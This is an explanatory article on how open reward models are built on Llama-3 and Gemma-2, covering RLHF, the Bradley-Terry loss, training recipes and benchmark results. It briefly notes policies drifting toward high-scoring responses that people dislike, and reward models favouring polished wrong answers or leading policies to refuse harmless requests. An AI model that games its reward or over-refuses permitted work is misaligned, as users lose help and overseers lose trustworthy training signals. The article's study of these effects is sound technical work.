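# How open reward models are built on Gemma-2 and Llama-3

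## Reward models and the open language models beneath them

A reward model takes a prompt (the user's request) and a response, and estimates how much people would prefer that response, usually as a single number. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, choose among candidate answers and filter training data. To build a reward model, they almost always start with an existing language model, called the base model, and train it further, which adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network). From 2024 on, most of the reward models that alignment researchers could download were built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama-3 and Google's Gemma-2.

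### Why a score has to be learned

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This differs from the goal of giving a useful answer, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Nobody has a formula for usefulness, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues expected human feedback to help most in cases like this, where intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

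People cannot score responses fast enough for training. About 40 OpenAI contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. The training that followed used 256,000 responses from each model, and the algorithm needed a score for each one before it could adjust the weights. OpenAI trained models of three sizes, so people would have had to judge at least 750,000 responses on demand. Researchers instead fit a model to a sample of human comparisons and use it to score the remaining responses.

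Those scores estimate the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that their procedure aligned the model with their own labellers and researchers, and they did not claim to align it with human values in general. Even within such a group, people often disagree. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

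Some tasks, such as many mathematics problems, need no reward model because a program can check the answer. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such rule-based rewards as accurate but narrow, and trained reward models as the most common choice for open-ended requests.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarizing text. InstructGPT extended it to almost any kind of instruction, using three steps that later work has largely kept.

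The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them.

Step two produces the reward model. For each prompt a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse member. OpenAI took a language model, removed the layer that outputs word probabilities, put in its place a layer that outputs one number, and trained the result to give the better response in each pair the higher number. (The loss function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance of a preference to the difference between two scores.)

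In step three, the fine-tuned model from step one becomes the policy, the model being trained. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The 31,000 prompts in this step had no human labels. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85% of the time when comparing them with those of GPT-3 at the same size, 175 billion parameters (individual weights). They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

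Anthropic followed the same plan for its assistant, with some changes. Bai and colleagues had no supervised step with human-written answers. Their crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate set of conversations, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The project collected about 162,000 comparisons in all.

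Anthropic also repeated the last two steps in a loop. Each week for about five weeks, the team had crowdworkers compare responses from newly trained policies, added these comparisons to the data, and trained new reward models and policies. The team did this because a reward model is trained on few excellent responses, so it is least reliable on the kind of responses a well-trained policy produces. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the earliest data but only 67% of those from the latest, where both responses tended to be good.

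A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Anthropic's crowdworkers often talked to a system that did this, usually with N set to 16, and about a third of the comparisons came from its replies.

### What the training maximises

A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. If nothing restrains the policy, it can drift toward odd responses that score well and that people would dislike. RLHF therefore charges a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

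E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E denotes the average over the policy's responses. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y given x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, which is normally the model produced in step one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely write. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

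This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π⋆, multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because the objective for a given prompt equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π⋆ ). The choice of π doesn't affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆.

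Since β divides the score, a small β lets the reward outweigh the starting model's probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the better answer scores one point higher. The better answer's probability rises to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, because adding the same amount to all of them multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

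No one can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. PPO instead approaches the solution gradually, by subtracting β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) from each score and training on the result, but it often stops far short. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and Anthropic set it to 0.001. At Anthropic's value, a one-point advantage in score would in theory multiply a response's odds by e to the power of 1,000, but no actual policy moved nearly that far. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the whole penalty was under a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have done without it. In runs like these, the length of training presumably limits how far the policy moves more than β does.

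Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this to train the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge reports that simpler methods like DPO work better in many cases. A separate reward model may therefore not always be the best choice for training alone, but it remains useful for best-of-N and for filtering data, which both require scores for existing responses.

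### The Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families

Scoring an answer about tax law or a Python script requires the ability to read it and some knowledge of the subject. Preference datasets are far too small to teach either. Meta pretrained Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, whereas preference datasets contain tens of thousands to tens of millions of comparisons, most of them no more than a few thousand tokens long. OpenAI's reward model began to overfit (memorise its examples) after a single pass through the data. If a reward model is built on a pretrained language model, the comparisons only have to teach it which responses people prefer. Bai and colleagues found that reward models became steadily more accurate as the underlying language model grew, which fits this account. Reward models also carry over some of the base model's values.

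Both families come as pretrained checkpoints, trained only to predict text, and as instruction-tuned checkpoints, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Meta labels its instruction-tuned checkpoints "Instruct" and Google labels them "it". Llama-3.3 comes only in an instruction-tuned version. In the sizes below, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Release | Date | Sizes |
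|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B |
| Llama-3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Llama-3.2 | September 2024 | 1B, 3B; also 11B and 90B with image input |
| Llama-3.3 | December 2024 | 70B |
| Gemma-2 | June 2024 | 9B, 27B |
| Gemma-2 | July 2024 | 2B |

Google announced the two larger Gemma-2 models on 27 June 2024, according to LatestLY (2024), and the smallest on 31 July, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024). Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* describes the 2B model as distilled, meaning that it learned from the outputs of larger models. Some of what a reward model inherits from Gemma-2 2B may therefore come from larger Google models.

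The middle sizes suit reward modelling well. An 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, which is small enough for a university group to use. A reward model also does not have to be the same size as its policy. OpenAI used a single 6B reward model for all its policies, up to 175B, after finding that 175B reward models could be unstable to train.

Both families are popular among the 21 top performers that Malik and colleagues list. Nine have Llama in their names and four have Gemma-2-27B. The list also includes general-purpose Claude and Gemini models that judge answers in writing (generative reward models). A reward model that the company Skywork built on Llama-3.1-8B ranked first, ahead of systems that are probably many times larger.

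### What "open" covers

People call a model open when they can download its weights, but the word can also refer to the training data and code, and few projects release all three. Meta and Google publish the weights of Llama-3 and Gemma-2 under their own licences, which restrict some uses, but neither company has released the pretraining text. In 2022, Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons but not the models trained on them. A reward model can thus have open weights, preference data and code, yet be built on a base model whose pretraining text is not public. Anyone who finds an odd preference in such a reward model may be able to trace it to the base model, but not to the documents the base model was trained on.

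Open weights matter to researchers because the leading laboratories do not release their reward models. OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail in 2022 how they built theirs, but outsiders cannot run those models on new text. With downloadable weights, a researcher can score any response, examine the network's internal activity, or train two reward models on identical data from different base models and compare them. It is harder to know how far findings from open models apply to the private reward models behind commercial chatbots, because although the basic recipe is probably similar, the data and scale are not public.

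Llama-3.3, the most recent release in either the Gemma-2 or Llama-3 family, is two years old as of December 2026, and Google and Meta have both moved on to newer models. Researchers still use both families, probably in part because so many earlier results start from the same checkpoints. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 40,500 labelled comparisons, then used them to train a policy that also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a conventional 8B reward model, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat responses, rose from 27.4 to 33.2, while DPO on the same comparisons reached 29.8. However, the policy trained with the reward model fell from 55.4 to 52.7 on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge.

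## Turning a language model into a scorer

Turning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a reward model changes little of its structure. The developer replaces the output layer, which has about 525 million weights, with a reward head that has about 4,000. The rest of the network starts with the original model's weights.

### From text to a single number

Skywork's model card for its Gemma-2-27B reward model includes an example in which Jane has 12 apples, gives away four, buys one, and shares the rest equally among herself and her two siblings. The answer in one response is three apples each. The other response leaves out Jane and gets 4.5. Scoring either response takes a single pass through the network.

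The software first puts the question and the response into the base model's chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Meta and Google trained their instruction-tuned models on conversations laid out this way, but with different tokens, so a reward model needs the template of the model it is built on, whether Llama-3 or Gemma-2.

The network then represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises these lists layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response. In Llama-3's layout, the last token is the marker that closes the assistant's turn. The network also produces outputs at all earlier positions, but the standard recipe discards them in both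 training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes.

The reward head turns the last hidden state into a score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the last token's hidden state for prompt x and response y, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is one extra number. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the results, and adds b. The score can be any number, positive or negative. *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uses the same formula and takes the last token that is not padding. (Padding is filler that software adds to shorter texts so that it can process several at once.)

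Developers usually set w to small random values at the start, so the first scores are meaningless, even though the hidden states already hold much information about the text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) initialized w this way for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it in *Skywork-Reward*.

The reward model processes each response in a preference pair separately, using the same network, so it can also score a response that isn't part of a pair.

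### From preferences to a loss

People supply choices, not scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly all open reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each response a strength, exp(r), and sets the chance of winning to that response's share of the total:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

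Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This is the sigmoid function σ applied to the difference between the scores, so

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as the first rises further above the second.

The formula makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If they prefer A to B by odds of three to one, and B to C by the same odds, they must prefer A to C by nine to one. The formula also cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Either restriction may not hold for a group of labellers with mixed tastes, but the formula uses only one number per response, which is what best-of-N and reinforcement learning require.

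Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. For one pair the result is the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.8. The difference is 1.3, so the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1.3), or 0.786. The loss is −log 0.786, or 0.241. If the labeller had picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.214 and the loss 1.541. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and an untrained one starts near this value if its random scores are small.

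In principle, the loss also accounts for disagreement between labellers. If three in four prefer one response, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, about 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. But most preference datasets record a single choice per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes a network that can memorise its examples towards probabilities ever closer to 100%.

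### Which pairs move the weights

Write Δ for r_chosen − r_rejected. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The size of the gradient is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response. This is 0.214 in the worked example and 0.5 for a pair with equal scores. For a pair that the model gets right by five points, it is only 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of the equal-score value. Easy pairs soon contribute almost nothing to training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, meaning that training concentrates on difficult pairs without anyone selecting them.

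This is a problem when labels are noisy. If a labeller clicks the wrong button and the reward model correctly favours the other response by five points, the slope is 0.993, nearly the maximum. The loss does not distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones, and since labellers often disagree, many pairs that look hard may be ones on which people differ.

The slope is only part of what determines an update, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out. For the weights of the reward head, the full gradient is

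∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Each update moves w towards the chosen response's hidden state and away from the rejected one's. The size of the step depends on the reward model's error, as it should, but also on how far apart the two hidden states are. Xie and colleagues derived an upper bound of the same form on the size of the update to the rest of the network. They then measured gradients for pairs with nearly identical errors and found that the gradients grew with the distance between the hidden states.

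A refusal of a dangerous request and a response that gives the instructions have very different hidden states, but two programs that differ by one faulty line have similar ones, even though only one program is correct. On the benchmark RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances between hidden states and the smallest gradients. The standard loss therefore gives the least training signal on some of the pairs where a reward model most needs to detect small differences.

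### Scores have no fixed zero

The loss, like the RLHF objective, depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. If r(x, y) fits the data, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits it equally well for any function c of the prompt. The constant b in the reward head is a simple example of such a c. It cancels out of every difference, so its gradient is always zero.

Skywork's published scores for the apple problem show what this means in practice:

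| Reward model | Correct response | Wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.5625 | −8.5 | 9.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 13.6875 | −9.1875 | 22.88 |

Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, and both rank the responses correctly. But the first gives the correct answer a score of 0.56, while the second gives it almost 14, so a score of 0.56 from the first model does not indicate a mediocre answer.

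For the same reason, scores for different prompts are not comparable. A poem with a score of 5 is not necessarily better than a proof with a score of 3. The scores may still carry some information across prompts because they come from one network, but nothing in the loss guarantees it. Anyone who filters training data by keeping every response above a fixed threshold is relying on that comparison, so ranking the responses to each prompt separately is safer. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks within each prompt when they compared different reward models' preferences, because the range of scores also varies from model to model.

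Score differences also deserve some scepticism. Taken literally, a difference of 22.88 means that people would prefer the wrong answer about once in nine billion comparisons, which no dataset of 80,000 pairs could support. The gap reflects how far training happened to stretch the scores, so only the ranking and perhaps the rough size of the gap are reliable.

### How much of the network to train

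Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the base model along with the reward head. This gives training the most freedom to adapt the model, but it takes a lot of memory. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight in addition to the weight and its gradient, so an 8B model that fits in 16 gigabytes for scoring usually needs more than 100 gigabytes for training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, made by multiplying two thin matrices:

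W′ = W + (α / r) · B A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Llama-3.2-3B has hidden states with 3,072 entries, so a square matrix of that width has about 9.4 million weights. At rank 32, B and A together have about 197,000 weights, or 2% as many. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the base model. The reward head has no pretrained weights to correct, so developers train it in full alongside the LoRA matrices, as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) does.

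Another option is to freeze the whole base model and train only a head. *OR Else* (2026) does this with Llama-3.2-1B and 8,000 preference pairs. Its head is larger than usual, with an extra layer and about a million weights, but it can use only the information already in the base model's last hidden state.

### Three recipes

Skywork has published two generations of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which used far more data. The third recipe below comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), in which a University of Oxford group trained pairs of small reward models with identical settings to isolate the influence of the base model.

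| | Skywork-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Oxford group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it | Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 Instruct (1B to 8B), Qwen3 (0.6B to 8B) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it |
| Preference pairs | about 80,000 | 26 million | 13,000 to 106,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 in early runs, 10,240 in final runs | 16 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 in early runs | 2 |
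| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (8B), 1 × 10⁻⁶ (27B) | set by model size in early runs, constant schedule in final runs | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Longest input | – | 16K tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| LoRA | – | – | rank 32, α = 64 |

The batch size is the number of pairs whose gradients the optimiser averages before each weight update, and the learning rate controls how large the update is. Skywork appears to have used full fine-tuning, which normally needs a lower learning rate than LoRA.

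The recipes differ more in the amount of data than in the number of updates. Skywork-Reward took about 1,280 steps. Its successor had more than 300 times as many pairs, but with a batch size of 10,240, one pass takes only about 2,540 steps. Liu and colleagues found that the large batches cut training compute by about 35% without changing final performance. The Oxford group's runs on Skywork's data took about 9,600 steps with much smaller batches.

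The limit on input length matters because the score depends on the last token. If a text is too long, the developer has to drop the example or cut off its end, and the score for a truncated response can't reflect how the response finishes. In the first Skywork dataset, a prompt and response together average a little over 600 tokens. The Oxford group's limit of 1,024 tokens therefore fits a typical example but not the longest ones, while the 512-token limit in *OR Else* would cut many examples short.

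### How many passes through the data

For years, developers usually trained reward models for one pass through the data, or epoch, because OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model had begun to overfit after that. However, each response in OpenAI's rankings appeared in up to eight pairs, so a single pass through the shuffled pairs could show the network the same text eight times. Lambert describes the remedy of keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in the same batch. Many newer datasets have only one pair for most prompts, so a second pass through them repeats each text less often than OpenAI's first pass did.

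Malik and colleagues tested this practice directly in a project that trained 120 reward models. The results below are average scores on RewardBench 2 for reward models built on Tülu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. All of them used the same preference data.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
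| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch added about three points and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every epoch after the first made the reward model worse. Presumably the model still has something to learn after one epoch at a lower rate, but has already begun to memorise the examples after one at the highest.

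The gains were smaller elsewhere. With Skywork's data in place of the original mix, the score rose from 65.6 to 66.7 after a second epoch, and with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base model, it rose from 63.4 to 63.7. Differences of this size may be noise. In the same project, two Tülu-based reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1, and two Llama-based ones scored 72.9 and 71.9. Of the best reward models for each of the 18 combinations of base model and data, eight were trained for two epochs. This is good evidence against a strict one-epoch rule, but it doesn't support always training for two.

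### Does the choice of loss matter?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss, and most aim to push the scores of chosen and rejected responses further apart. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with eight losses on the first Skywork dataset and tested each on RewardBench. In the formulas, Δ is again r_chosen − r_rejected, and γ, m, t and T are constants that the developer sets.

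| Loss | Formula for one pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 93.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log σ(Δ / T) | 93.7 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ · log σ(Δ) | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(Δ) − 0.5, 0))^γ · log σ(Δ) | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | −(σ(Δ)^(1 − t) − 1) / (1 − t) | 92.9 |
| Margin mean squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 |
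| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected)) | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry remains the best loss overall, but the top five losses score within half a point of one another. A gap that small probably means little. The temperature variant, for example, favours the same rankings as plain Bradley-Terry, because multiplying all the weights in the reward head by T cancels the temperature exactly. The two can differ only in how training proceeds. Bradley-Terry's lead over focal loss comes from the chat category, where it scored 95.8 against 94.3, a difference of about five of the category's 358 pairs. Focal loss scored slightly higher on harder chat questions and on reasoning.

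The two lowest scores are easier to explain. Margin mean squared error penalises differences that are too large as well as too small, so it pushes every pair towards the same gap, however obvious or subtle the preference. Cross-entropy does not let scores shift from prompt to prompt. It pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and that of every rejected one below, even though the worse answer to an easy question may be better than the best available answer to a hard one. Its chat score fell to 74.9, but its safety score of 94.0 was the highest of all eight, perhaps because refusing a harmful request is good in a more absolute sense.

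Other comparisons favour the plain Bradley-Terry loss as a default. Lambert recounts that Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2's reward models and dropped it for Llama 3. The margin required a wider gap between scores when labellers had expressed a stronger preference. Xie and colleagues tried two margin variants and label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, all three scored between 0.4 and 1.1 points below plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues used only the Bradley-Terry loss for the second Skywork generation. They also compared existing reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B on several benchmarks. Their own earlier model had a higher average than any with a modified loss, although one of these trailed by only 0.2 points. They caution that the result covers only this series.

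Changing how much each pair counts may be more promising than changing the shape of the loss. Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the average distance between a pair's hidden states, divided by the distance for that pair, to offset the imbalance they had found. On Skywork's data, this raised the Llama-3.2-3B reward model's RewardBench average from 80.3 to 81.5. Its reasoning score rose from 67.1 to 74.6, while its chat score fell from 86.0 to 83.8. The average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of base model and dataset, compared with a standard loss whose learning rate they had tuned. The overall improvement is modest, but the large gain is on reasoning, where their gradient analysis predicts it.

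### Traps when loading a reward model

A reward model can give wrong scores without an error message, since any number is a valid output. Skywork's model card lists a few settings that matter for Gemma-2-27B. The most serious concerns attention, the operation through which each token's hidden state draws on earlier ones. Software libraries offer several implementations of attention that should give nearly identical results, but Skywork tells users of this reward model to choose "flash_attention_2" or "eager" because the default may contain bugs that significantly degrade its performance. The likely cause is that the default implementation did not properly handle an extra step that Gemma-2 uses to limit the size of its attention scores, which Llama-3 lacks.

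The chat template is another source of error. Both the template and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) can add a beginning-of-text marker. A user who applies the template and then tokenises the result may end up with two, an input unlike any in training. Skywork's example code avoids this by doing both in one step. Users also have to leave out the marker that opens a new assistant turn, which chat software normally appends to get a reply. Otherwise, the reward head would read the hidden state of the wrong token.

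Numerical precision matters less, but low precision can produce ties. The example code loads the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a very wide range but low resolution. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 1/16, and between 16 and 32 only multiples of 1/8. This is why the Llama-based reward model's score for the correct apple answer is exactly 13.6875. Two good responses can easily receive the same score, and best-of-N must then choose between them arbitrarily. The arbitrary choice does little harm, since even a difference of 1/8 corresponds to a preference probability of only 53%.

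The apple problem is also a quick test of the setup. If the Gemma-based reward model gives scores far from 0.5625 and −8.5, the user has probably made one of these mistakes.

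## How reward models are tested and what the scores predict

Most tests of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy, so the apple problem counts as one correct pair for both Skywork reward models.

### The first RewardBench

Developers used to measure pairwise accuracy on comparisons held back from older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling on such tests at 60% to 70%, because labellers disagree so often. For their own benchmark they looked for pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

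| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good answer to an ordinary request | Clearly weaker answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that does what the prompt asks | Similar or more polished answer that misses the point |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or a helpful answer to a harmless one that sounds alarming | The opposite behaviour |
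| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct solution or working code | Wrong solution or code with a bug |

The final score averages the categories. In 2024 it also included some older test sets at half weight.

Starling-RM-34B topped the list in Ai2's announcement of *RewardBench* in March 2024. Meta released Llama-3 a month later, and reward models built on its 8B version soon took the top three places. The best of them, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, compared with 81.4 for Starling-RM-34B.

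Reward models had nearly perfect scores in the Chat category from the start, with ArmoRM at 96.9%. Chat Hard was much more difficult. Starling-RM-34B got 92% on one of its subsets but only 31% on another, in which the rejected response answers a closely related question. A score so far below chance means the model consistently rewards some feature of the wrong answers, probably their polish.

Average scores can also hide opposite faults. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests but the helpful answer for 95% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, used as a reward model, scored 93% and 42% on the same two subsets. A policy trained with UltraRM-13B would probably answer too many dangerous requests, while one trained with Qwen1.5-14B-Chat would probably refuse too many harmless ones.

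### How the scores saturated

Within about half a year, Skywork's Gemma-2-27B reward model had reached about 94. Several others reached 95, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.4 in 2025. At this level the benchmark can hardly separate the leaders. The two chat categories are small, so a score near 95 has a standard error of roughly half a point, as large as many of the gaps between top models.

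It is also unclear what the last few points of a RewardBench score measure. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three people judge a sample of RewardBench pairs, and their judgements matched the labels about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 89% on safety. A reward model that scores 95 therefore matches the labels more often than those people did. This can reflect better judgement, since a person may overlook a bug that the reward model detects. But some categories also offer shortcuts. The mathematics pairs, for example, set human-written reference solutions against wrong answers from language models, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style of each. Leaks of test prompts into training data may also have raised some scores.

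### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, on which leading reward models score about 20 points lower. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Most older benchmarks reuse prompts from such tests, so a reward model may do well on both simply because its developers trained on similar material.

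In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones. A reward model passes only if it gives the right response the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This format explains part of the drop in scores. If a reward model has an independent 90% chance of scoring the right response above each wrong one, it ranks the right response above all three only 73% of the time.

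| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses, fully or in part | Comply with the request |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
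| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers |

The labelling method differs by domain. For factuality, two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked the responses independently, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, because otherwise a good answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a poor one that obeys it, with no clear winner. Team members checked every math and safety item by hand.

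The Ties domain covers questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Let c_max and c_min be the highest and lowest scores among the valid answers, and w_max the highest score among the invalid ones. The reward model has to meet two conditions:

c_min > w_max

c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min

The first condition requires every valid answer to score higher than every invalid one. The second requires the gap between valid and invalid answers to exceed the spread among the valid ones. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two. If a reward model gives "red" 5, "orange" 4, the other valid colours between 4 and 5, and the best wrong answer 3.5, it meets the first condition but not the second. A policy trained on these scores would gain one point by switching from "orange" to "red", but only half a point by replacing the wrong answer with "orange".

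The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These are the results for some of the main reward models built on Llama-3 and Gemma-2:

| Reward model | Average | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 37.2 |
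| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 37.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 67.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 45.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 72.5 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 64.5 | 35.0 |

The averages in the middle of the table are too close to rank. Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the average, but three have fewer than 200 prompts, so the average has a standard error of about one point. The scores for individual domains are more informative. Safety and Focus scores are close to the maximum, while most of these reward models are not far above chance at recognising whether a response follows a precise instruction. The precise-instruction domain accounts for about two thirds of the 7.4-point lead that Skywork's 8B model has over QRM-Gemma-2-27B.

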